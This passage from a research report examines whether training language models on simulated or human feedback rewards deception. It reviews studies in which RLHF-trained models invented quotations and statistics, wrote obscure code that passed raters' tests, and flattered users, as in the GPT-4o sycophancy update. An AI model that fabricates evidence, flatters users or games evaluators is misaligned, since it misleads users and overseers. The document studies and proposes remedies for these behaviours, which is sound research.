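| A market or campaign with active rivals and journalists | People with a motive and the time to investigate | When they publish |
| Regulators and courts | Officials who can demand evidence | Months or years later |

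Replacing simulated shoppers with real survey participants only moves a test from the first row of the table to the second. El and Zou's human test used survey participants, so it cannot measure how much a false pitch would eventually hurt the seller.

To include the later penalties, let *G* be everything a false claim earns before someone exposes it, *r* the probability that an institution penalises it, and *L* the loss if that happens. If the sender keeps what it has already earned, the expected value of the claim is

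*G* − *rL*.

A one-off choice provides information only about *G*. Suppose a false health claim brings in an extra $100,000 a month for two years, or $2.4 million, and a regulator would impose $5 million in fines and refunds. The company can expect to gain $1.9 million from the claim if the chance of enforcement is 10%, but to lose $100,000 if the chance is 50%. Shoppers comparing the honest and false pitches would make the same choices in both cases.

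## Does feedback from real people stop models from learning to deceive?

Replacing simulated raters with people removes the errors that only simulated raters make, but models are still rewarded for lies that people also believe. How many lies are rewarded depends partly on how a developer collects the feedback. Developers may tell paid raters to look for mistakes, while ordinary users click on, vote for or react to what they like, usually without checking whether it is true.

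### Three minutes to check an answer

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran a widely cited experiment with paid raters, reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method described in Lambert's book, then asked the raters to judge answers from before and after the training without saying which were which.

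In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The 35 raters, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, could see the passage but had only three minutes per question. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), which most people would need about 15 minutes to read. In the other task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own test inputs. In both tasks, raters earned more for correct verdicts.

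The table shows how often people approved wrong answers, counting only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and source of the reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, a model of chatbot users' votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, a model of people's verdicts on arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

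Training hardly improved the accuracy of the answers, so the models had mainly become more convincing. One trained model, asked about funding for open-access journals, defended the wrong answer with invented quotations full of economic statistics. A rater agreed because the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct". The model had also invented evidence before training, but less convincingly. The trained programming model wrote code that was hard to read but passed the three to five tests that raters typically tried.

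Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward based on whether their answers were actually correct. Those models became more accurate, and they misled raters far less often when their answers were wrong. This suggests that the other models learned to mislead because of the flawed reward, not because of reinforcement learning in general.

### A dispute about the reading task

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2025) argues that errors in the experiment's code explain much of the result. During training, the code cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The model being trained could therefore rarely work out the right answer, and the reward model, which received none of the passage, could not recognise it. This left more persuasive arguments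 as almost the only way to get a higher reward.

When Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full passages, switched to a newer model and made some other changes, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall as the reward rose, so the shortened passages do not fully explain the original result.

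The critique does not undermine all of the original study. Chandna and colleagues retrained a model for only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human evaluation. In the programming task, the code truncated only about a third of the problem descriptions. Wen and colleagues defended the limits as realistic because human raters often cannot check a long source either, but their paper had not mentioned the limits.

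The study is therefore weak evidence about ordinary training, where a competent developer would supply the passage. It is more relevant to simulated audiences, because El and Zou's shoppers and the jurors in Wei and colleagues' courtroom games were by design unable to see the source.

Later work has confirmed that training on human feedback does not eliminate deception. In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) had models talk with simulated listeners. In one scenario, the model played a seller trying to get a buyer to view a house. Models trained with RLHF deceived at an average rate of 43%, according to an LLM judge. That figure alone does not show whether RLHF made them more or less deceptive.

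### Confident answers look more accurate

Raters can also miss errors because of how a text sounds. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) collected ratings of news summaries, how-to guides and product descriptions, most of them written by language models. One group of crowdworkers marked specific errors, while another rated each text's overall quality. Refusals lowered the quality ratings most, while factual errors and departures from the source lowered them much less. A sender trained on such ratings would therefore get higher ratings by inventing a missing detail than by declining to write the description.

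In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues told models to write either assertively or cautiously, and compared the crowdworkers' verdicts with their own careful checks. The crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and missed more in assertive texts. They also thought the cautious texts contained more factual errors than texts written without either instruction, although the researchers had found fewer. The researchers knew what they were testing, so their checks were not fully independent. Their conclusion is about how people read, so it should not depend much on the age of the models.

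In the break-even rule, assertive wording lowers *q*, the chance of detection, without any downside for the sender. Human raters may be more easily swayed by it than simulated ones. In the comparison based on Reddit replies, confident wording helped persuade people but had no clear effect on models.

### An update that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the updated model as noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

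The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes that this signal and other changes, including to memory and data freshness, weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It also acknowledges that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

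Users' approval also misled OpenAI when it tested the update. In A/B tests, which give some users the new version and compare the results, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and trusted the users' reaction. It completed the release on Friday 25 April, saw by Sunday that the model was not behaving as intended, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

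This episode shows that real users can reward behaviour that a developer later considers harmful. It is weaker evidence about deception, because OpenAI published no figures on false claims, and agreeing with someone deceives them only if it creates or strengthens a false belief. OpenAI also changed several things at once, so its account doesn't show how much the thumbs ratings contributed.

### Clicks, hearts and changed opinions

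In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues at Meta (2025) came close to repeating El and Zou's sales task with real readers. They collected past advertisements that differed only in their text and trained a reward model to give a higher score to the version that people had clicked more often. They then used the reward model to train a model that suggests new wording to advertisers. In a ten-week trial with about 35,000 advertisers, the click rate was 6.7% higher than with a model trained only to imitate a curated set of advertisements.

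The trial mainly measured clicks, views and the numbers of advertisements and variations, so it does not show whether the texts became less truthful. Readers also click before they buy or use anything. Jiang and colleagues would have preferred to reward purchases, but these were too rare to give a clear signal. Advertisers, who should know their own products, can edit or reject the system's suggestions, a safeguard that El and Zou's system lacked.

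In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, another Meta project, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a reward model to predict the hearts that people sometimes add to answers from the company's chatbot. They used it in training alongside reward models for helpfulness and safety. When they gave hearts the most weight, users left 28% more of them, but the average helpfulness score fell by 16%. The share of responses containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%, apparently because users often add a heart at the end of a conversation.

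Han and colleagues found that people also gave hearts to factual answers they thought were correct. But the reward model was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones, so the researchers considered it useful only for tone and style. Their results for the trained chatbots cover helpfulness, safety, refusals and hearts, but not factual accuracy.

Training on evidence of what persuades real people does not always make a model less truthful. Accuracy fell slightly when Hackenburg and colleagues chose replies by their predicted effect on people's opinions. But when they trained models to imitate about 9,000 of the conversations that had changed people's opinions most, the share of accurate claims rose by 4.9 percentage points, although the models did not become clearly more persuasive. The models may have become more accurate by copying these conversations, some of which came from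 stronger models.

### How human and simulated raters compare

| | Human raters | Simulated raters |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Patchy, but includes personal experience of products, places and people | Broad, but limited to the training data and the prompt |
| Time | Seconds or minutes for each text | Enough to process a long text in full, if the developer supplies it |
| Access to sources | Can often search or open a link, but rarely do | Usually only what the prompt contains |
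| Stake in the outcome | A fee or bonus for paid raters; money, health or reputation for users | None, although the prompt may describe one |
| Consistency | People vary, but share some biases | Respondents played by the same model share many errors |

A model can compare a long argument with its source in seconds, while Wen and colleagues' human raters ran out of time. But this advantage helps only if the developer gives the model the source and asks it to compare the two, as the auditor in the courtroom study showed.

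Having a stake in whether a claim is true gives people a reason to check it, but doesn't make them able to. Wen and colleagues' raters could double their pay for a reading question by judging the answer correctly, yet they still approved most of the trained models' wrong answers. Users who click on an advertisement or add a heart lose nothing at that moment if the text is false.

### Why consistency matters

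Human raters could be safer than simulated ones even if they make just as many mistakes, because their mistakes vary more. Suppose that rater *i* gives message *m* the score

*v*(*m*) + *s*(*m*) + *e*ᵢ(*m*),

where *v*(*m*) is the score the message deserves, *s*(*m*) is an error that all the raters share, and *e*ᵢ(*m*) is the rater's own independent error. Averaging the scores of *n* raters divides the variance of the individual errors by *n*, but leaves the shared error unchanged. A sender can learn to exploit a shared error because the same kind of message scores too highly every time. It cannot learn much from errors that point in a different direction with each rater.

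As an invented example, suppose each simulated shopper has a 90% chance of preferring a false pitch to an honest one, and each real shopper has a 55% chance. If shoppers decide independently and a coin settles ties, the false pitch will win almost every majority vote among 20 simulated shoppers, but only about 67% of votes among 20 real ones. Real shoppers would therefore reward the sender's deception much less consistently. With 1,000 real shoppers, however, the false pitch would win about 99.9% of votes. Collecting more human feedback averages out random errors, but makes a small shared bias easier to exploit.

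Simulated raters seem more likely than human raters to share the same errors. Each of Pohl and colleagues' models favoured the same comments whichever persona it played, and Morris and colleagues' simulated poll barely improved with ten times as many respondents. Human judgments are less uniform. The correlation between different raters' verdicts on Wen and colleagues' programs was only 0.63, and Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers agreed much less about factual errors than about refusals (agreement scores of 0.64 and 0.94).

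Variation between people may also explain why one attempt to train on their reactions did not clearly help. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) took pairs of arguments for the same claim and trained a model to prefer the one that had shifted a reader's opinion more. When 835 people read texts from several models, this training showed no clear advantage over an earlier stage that only imitated persuasive arguments. Different readers had rated the two arguments in each pair, so differences between the readers could have hidden differences between the arguments. Another possible reason is that both stages used the same data. The study measured changes in attitude, not truthfulness.

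But people's errors do not always cancel out. In Wen and colleagues' study, training the models made 71% to 76% of raters in the reading task, and 90% in the programming task, err more often. Han and colleagues' reward model also predicted users' combined taste. Across ten versions of the chatbot, its average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in how often people added hearts to messages, even though people reacted to only about one message in a thousand.

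Developers also tend to remove the variety in human feedback themselves. Han et al., Jiang et al. and Hackenburg et al. each trained a reward model on people's responses and used its scores to shape or select the final text. A reward model averages many different people into one consistent rater, which keeps their shared biases and adds its own errors. The sender then learns from this artificial rater rather than directly from people.

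Human inconsistency is therefore plausibly a safeguard, but the evidence is indirect. None of these experiments trained the same sender on the same messages, once with human raters and once with simulated raters, and counted the false claims in each case.

### What human feedback removes and what it leaves

In the earlier formula for simulated persuasion, *d* was the extra credit that only simulated people give a false claim. If the raters are representative of the eventual audience and their choices train the sender directly, *d* disappears, so the sender no longer gains from lies that work only on a language model. A reward model can bring some of that error back, as Han and colleagues' did when it failed to distinguish factual from non-factual answers.

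Feedback from real people still rewards some false claims. These include claims that people cannot check in the time available, invented figures that sound authoritative, errors in confident prose, and lies whose harm appears only after the rating. For example, a person who clicks on an advertisement rewards its false claim, but might punish the same claim in a rating after the product arrives.

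## How can a synthetic audience be made safer to train or evaluate against?

A more realistic audience would not be enough, because real people also reward lies they can't detect. Researchers have tried changing both the audience and the reward. Of the remedies below, only letting simulated buyers find out what they bought has produced a model that served real people better in an experiment.

### Penalising deception separately from approval

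The most direct remedy is to subtract something from the reward when the sender deceives. Wei and colleagues did this in their courtroom games. Their auditor model checked each trial for the 11 misaligned strategies, and the reward became

*r* = μ₃ − μ₀ + 0.1 *r*_f − 0.3 Σₖ *x*ₖ,

where *x*ₖ is 1 if the auditor found strategy *k* anywhere in the trial and 0 if it did not. The rest is the original reward.

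After 200 training steps, the average number of misaligned strategies per trial had fallen by 57% for the smaller sender and 55% for the larger. The senders also gained less persuasive power, with belief shifts growing by 27% and 26%, compared with about 76% and 132% in the runs that rewarded belief shift alone.

A misaligned strategy still benefits the sender if it raises the juror's final belief by more than the 0.3 penalty. For example, a false confession that raises belief from 0.45 to 0.95 leaves the sender 0.2 better off. Each strategy is also penalized only once per trial, so inventing more facts after the first adds no penalty. This may be one reason the penalty reduced coercive strategies, such as dictating the juror's conclusion, more than distortive ones, such as false information.

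An imperfect auditor requires a larger penalty. If a lie adds *G* to the reward, and the auditor flags a share *a* of lies and wrongly flags a share *f* of honest arguments, the penalty must exceed *G* / (*a* − *f*), which is about 0.71 when *G* = 0.5, *a* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.1.

Two gentler remedies worked only temporarily. Listing the permitted and forbidden strategies in the prompt reduced misaligned strategies by 6% and 14% before training, and first having the senders imitate trials without such strategies reduced them by 16% to 45%. But the senders quickly returned to misaligned strategies once Wei and colleagues rewarded them only for shifting beliefs. Teaching the senders to recognise fabrications made them almost perfectly accurate at it, but they used about as many misaligned strategies as before, presumably because fabrication was still rewarded.

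Combining remedies worked better. When the senders first imitated clean trials written by GPT-5.4-mini and then trained with the penalty, misaligned strategies fell by 72% and 61%, while belief shifts grew by 31% and 49%.

A single model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, played the juror, imposed the penalties and measured the final results, so some of the improvement could come from senders learning to word their fabrications in ways this model misses. The human check of the auditor included trials by penalised senders, but it covered only 30 trials in all. Using a different auditor for the final measurement would be an easy safeguard.

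### Measuring the receiver's distance from the truth

A penalty for false statements misses true statements that mislead. Abdulhai and colleagues instead measure whether the receiver ends up further from the truth. In their house-viewing scenario, the truth is a list of features that the house has or lacks, such as a garage. Their measure, belief misalignment, is

*R* = (1/*n*) (Σᵢ |φᵢ − *b*ᵢ(*n*)| − Σᵢ |φᵢ − *b*ᵢ(0)|).

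Here φᵢ is 1 if the house has feature *i* and 0 if it does not, *b*ᵢ(0) is the buyer's initial belief that the house has the feature, and *b*ᵢ(*n*) is that belief after the seller's *n* messages. If the house has no garage and one message raises the buyer's belief in a garage from 0.5 to 0.9, the buyer's error grows by 0.4, so *R* is 0.4, whether the seller lied outright or only hinted.

Twenty people rated how deceptive 60 of the dialogues were. Their ratings correlated at 0.788 with belief misalignment, but only at 0.609 with the number of false statements. The second-best measure, how far beliefs move in either direction, correlated at 0.738. With so few dialogues, the difference between the top two could be due to chance.

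Abdulhai and colleagues then trained Llama-3.1-8B to minimise belief misalignment. It scored 0.11 for misalignment on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.49 for the standard instruction-tuned version. Its score for achieving the seller's goal was also lower, at 0.40 compared with 0.53. But the honesty training may not have caused this drop, because a model trained only to achieve the goal also scored 0.40. Training the model just to imitate a filtered set of dialogues reduced misalignment to 0.25 and kept the goal score at 0.52.

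This measure has a loophole when used as a penalty, because a seller can offset a lie by also telling a truth. If the house is quiet but has no garage, and the seller raises the buyer's belief in both features from 0.5 to 0.9, the total error is 1.0 before and after, so *R* is zero. Adding up only the increases in error would close the loophole.

The measure also relies on a language model to report what the buyer believes. If the model reports disbelief in a lie that people would accept, the measure does not penalize the lie. The measure also requires a known truth. When a product listing does not mention the material, as with El and Zou's watch case, there is no φ to compare the reported belief with.

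### Varying how receivers change their minds

Instead of changing the reward, a developer can make the audience more varied. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* does this with equations from psychology and economics that describe how people revise their beliefs. The starting point is Bayes' rule, which for a guilty-or-innocent verdict is

odds of guilt after = *L* × odds of guilt before,

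where *L* is how many times likelier the evidence is if the defendant is guilty. A common distorted version, Grether's rule, adds two exponents:

odds of guilt after = *L*^β × (odds of guilt before)^α.

Suppose a juror starts with a 10% belief in guilt (odds of 1 to 9) and hears evidence with *L* = 9. Under Bayes' rule, the odds become 1 to 1, or 50%. If α = 1, a juror with β = 0.5 underreacts and reaches only 25%, while a juror with β = 2 overreacts and reaches 90%.

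Large models could follow such rules from a prompt, but small ones needed training. The training reward was 1 minus the gap between the model's stated belief and the belief given by the equation. This training reduced the error by 26.5% for parameter values the models had not trained on.

That result shows how well the models fit an equation rather than people. To compare the models with people, the researchers estimated α and β for the judges in 446 sessions of the Old Bailey. Stronger models given these values matched the real verdicts about 5% to 9% better than models given a persona. However, the values came from the judges' own verdicts, so they gave the models information that the personas lacked.

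Training against a mix of receivers has not been shown to make senders more honest. Senders trained this way changed beliefs by 2.5% to 12% more than those trained only against Bayesian receivers, but the researchers did not count fabrications. The equations also treat all evidence as true, so a juror with β = 0.5 discounts a real confession and an invented one equally.

A model may also learn to exploit the quirks of one simulated user, and more variety can reduce this problem. *LOGIGEN* (2026) trained an AI agent with simulated users played by one model, once with nearly identical replies and once with more random ones. With the nearly identical replies, the agent's reward stayed high while its real ability at the tasks declined, and the more random replies reduced this effect. *MIMESIS* (2026) tests its trained agents on a panel of nine simulated users, but warns that different models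 may share biases and that nobody has tested the agents with people.

### Scoring answers by how well they predict one another

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, replace approval with a method called peer prediction. Several models answer the same question, and a separate model, the expert, estimates how likely one model's answer is before and after reading another's. The model whose answer the expert read, *A*ₛ, earns

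log Pr(*A*ₜ | *A*ₛ) − log Pr(*A*ₜ),

where *A*ₜ is the answer the expert is trying to predict. If reading *A*ₛ raises the estimate from 10% to 40%, the score is log 4, or about 1.4. If it lowers the estimate to 5%, the score is about −0.7. The idea is that honest, informative answers help predict other answers because they all reflect the same facts. Under the method's assumptions, no model can expect to gain by lying while the others are honest.

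Qiu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 50,000 deceptive answers, then retrained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores. The model recovered most of its lost accuracy, even though the expert model used in scoring had only 135 million parameters and nobody supplied correct answers. Retraining on the verdicts of an ordinary LLM judge worked less well, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters. Peer prediction takes more computing time, though. Evaluating about 37,000 questions took 20 to 80 hours on a graphics processor, compared with 10 to 30 for an LLM judge.

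The method works poorly in some fields. Its scores correlated with accuracy at 0.80 across mathematics topics, but at 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. It can also fail when deceptive models are common. In one test with four models, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones once at least half the models were deceptive, although a smaller expert did better.

This last weakness is serious for sales pitches. If training has taught every sender to guess that a laptop sleeve is neoprene, each false pitch helps predict the others, and peer prediction could reward the false claim they share. Researchers have not tried peer prediction on persuasive messages.

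### Giving the audience sources and search

A receiver with the product sheet could compare it with the pitch, but a model might not use the information it has. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) tested six models with claims backed by statistics, some of them impossible. The models usually identified the specific flaw when asked to review a claim on its own. But when they had to weigh several sources, impossible statistics swayed them nearly as much as valid ones, and prompting them to verify the claims did not solve the problem. A simulated shopper may therefore need a separate checking step before it chooses. Wei and colleagues did not test a juror who had the evidence list.

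Letting the audience search might make it easier to deceive if the sender can publish its own web pages. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) found that AI research agents adopted a false conclusion 61% of the time when it came from a source that looked highly authoritative, and 46% when it came from one with little authority. Presenting the falsehood as a research paper worked 61% of the time, compared with 37.5% for a social media post. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found that models were particularly likely to follow a false claim when a lookup tool returned it. No study here trained a sender against an audience that could search.

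### Letting buyers refuse, and find out later

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested an audience that learns the truth before giving its rating. In the main scenario, a shopping assistant sees a table of three products' features, while a simulated buyer must ask about them. The buyer can choose any product or none. The buyer would usually rate the assistant immediately, but in this method the buyer first learns whether the chosen product meets their requirement. Because this information comes from the table, the assistant cannot change it by writing a more persuasive answer.

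Training on immediate ratings increased buyers' satisfaction but made their choices worse. One buyer wanted a television with 8K resolution, and the assistant trained on immediate ratings falsely claimed that two of the three models had it. The assistant trained on later ratings correctly said that none did.

Liang and colleagues then tested two assistants, both trained on simulated ratings, with 200 people. The benefit score is −1 for buying a product that fails the requirement, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for buying the cheapest suitable product.

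| Result among people | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on later ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the truth (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the truth (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit to the buyer | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People liked the two assistants almost equally until they found out what they had bought. A company comparing them by immediate satisfaction would have seen no reason to prefer the honest one.

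Letting simulated buyers refuse to buy was not enough, since they could also refuse in the training that produced the misleading assistant. It is unclear whether this option helps at all, because Liang and colleagues did not compare it with a forced choice. The participants also shopped to meet assigned requirements and did not spend their own money. Learning the truth after a purchase would do little for buyers of credence goods, such as many health supplements, because they often cannot judge the quality even after use.

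### Checking simulated users against real ones

Researchers who test AI agents have begun to compare simulated users directly with people, most often on τ-bench, a set of customer service tasks where a user asks an agent to change an order or a flight. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, 451 people and 31 simulated users attempted the same 165 tasks with the same agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% of the time with simulated users. On an index of similarity to human users, the best simulated users scored 76.0 out of 100, while groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7.

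One simulated user also rated the agent much higher than people did, for example when asked whether it would use the agent again. This leniency could hide the annoyance that deception causes, although these tasks did not test lying.

Rewriting the prompt does not reliably make a simulated user more human. The researchers used their findings to write a more realistic persona for GPT-5-mini, but its index score on 50 tasks fell from 70.9 to 64.6. Some behaviours became more human and others less so. Training on human behaviour looks more promising. *OdysSim* (2026) reports that its 8-billion-parameter simulated user scored 93.2 for reacting to the agent as people do, close to the 93.5 that groups of people scored against one another in the earlier study.

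In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that changing only the model that played the user moved the agent's success rate from 67.0% to 75.9%. An improvement of a few points in a simulated test may therefore reflect the simulated user more than the agent. They also recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Simulated success rates differed from real ones by an average of 11.7 percentage points for American speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Part of these differences may come from how the researchers graded the tasks by difficulty. They called a task hardest if the agent had failed it in all five simulated runs, and some of those failures were probably bad luck.

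*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* recommends using simulated users for broad comparisons, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the agents still rank in the same order. To test for deception, the smaller set needs to include tasks in which agents lie.

### A test of how much falsehood pays

A validation test would show people and personas the same pitch in an honest version and a version with one false claim. Each reader would choose between one of these versions, a fixed rival product and buying nothing. Half the readers would also see the product sheet. If *H* and *F* are the shares who choose the honest and false versions, the quantity of interest is

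*D* = (*F* − *H*) among simulated readers − (*F* − *H*) among people.

A positive *D* means that the simulated audience gives the falsehood more credit than people do. The honest version should contain only what a truthful sender could write from the sheet. A third version that adds a true detail of the same kind would show whether readers are rewarding the falsehood or just the extra detail. The test could also measure later punishment by telling readers the truth after they choose and letting them decide whether to return the product.

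*A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) already has some of these features. Its personas came from real survey respondents. Each rated the believability of 240 false and 40 true claims of similar length, using a measure that matched a human experiment. The claims concerned events after the model's training data ended. When the researchers asked the model what it knew about each claim, it had no reliable factual basis for 108 of the false ones. The same check could separate familiar myths from unfamiliar inventions in a test of sales pitches. But the true and false claims were not versions of the same message, and rating a claim is different from choosing a product.

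The test needs many answers. To tell a 50% share from a 45% share, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.45 × 0.55) / 0.05² ≈ 1,560.

Comparing two such effects doubles the number per group, because random error enters from four groups instead of two.

| Question | Answers per group |
|---|---|
| Does a false claim change one audience's choices by 5 points? | 1,560 |
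| Does its effect differ by 5 points between people and personas? | 3,120 |
| Does its effect differ by 10 points between people and personas? | 780 |
| Does showing the product sheet change that difference by 5 points? | 6,240 |

Simulated answers are cheap, so a developer could collect ten times as many of them as human answers. The second question would then need only about 1,720 human answers per group. The developer could also recruit fewer people by having each one judge several products. If each person judged ten, and each person's answers were correlated at 0.05 with one another, the total would rise to about 2,490 answers per group, but from only 249 people.

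The answers should cover many different products and false claims. Thousands of answers about one laptop sleeve falsely described as "neoprene" would give a precise estimate of that word's effect but little evidence about other false claims.
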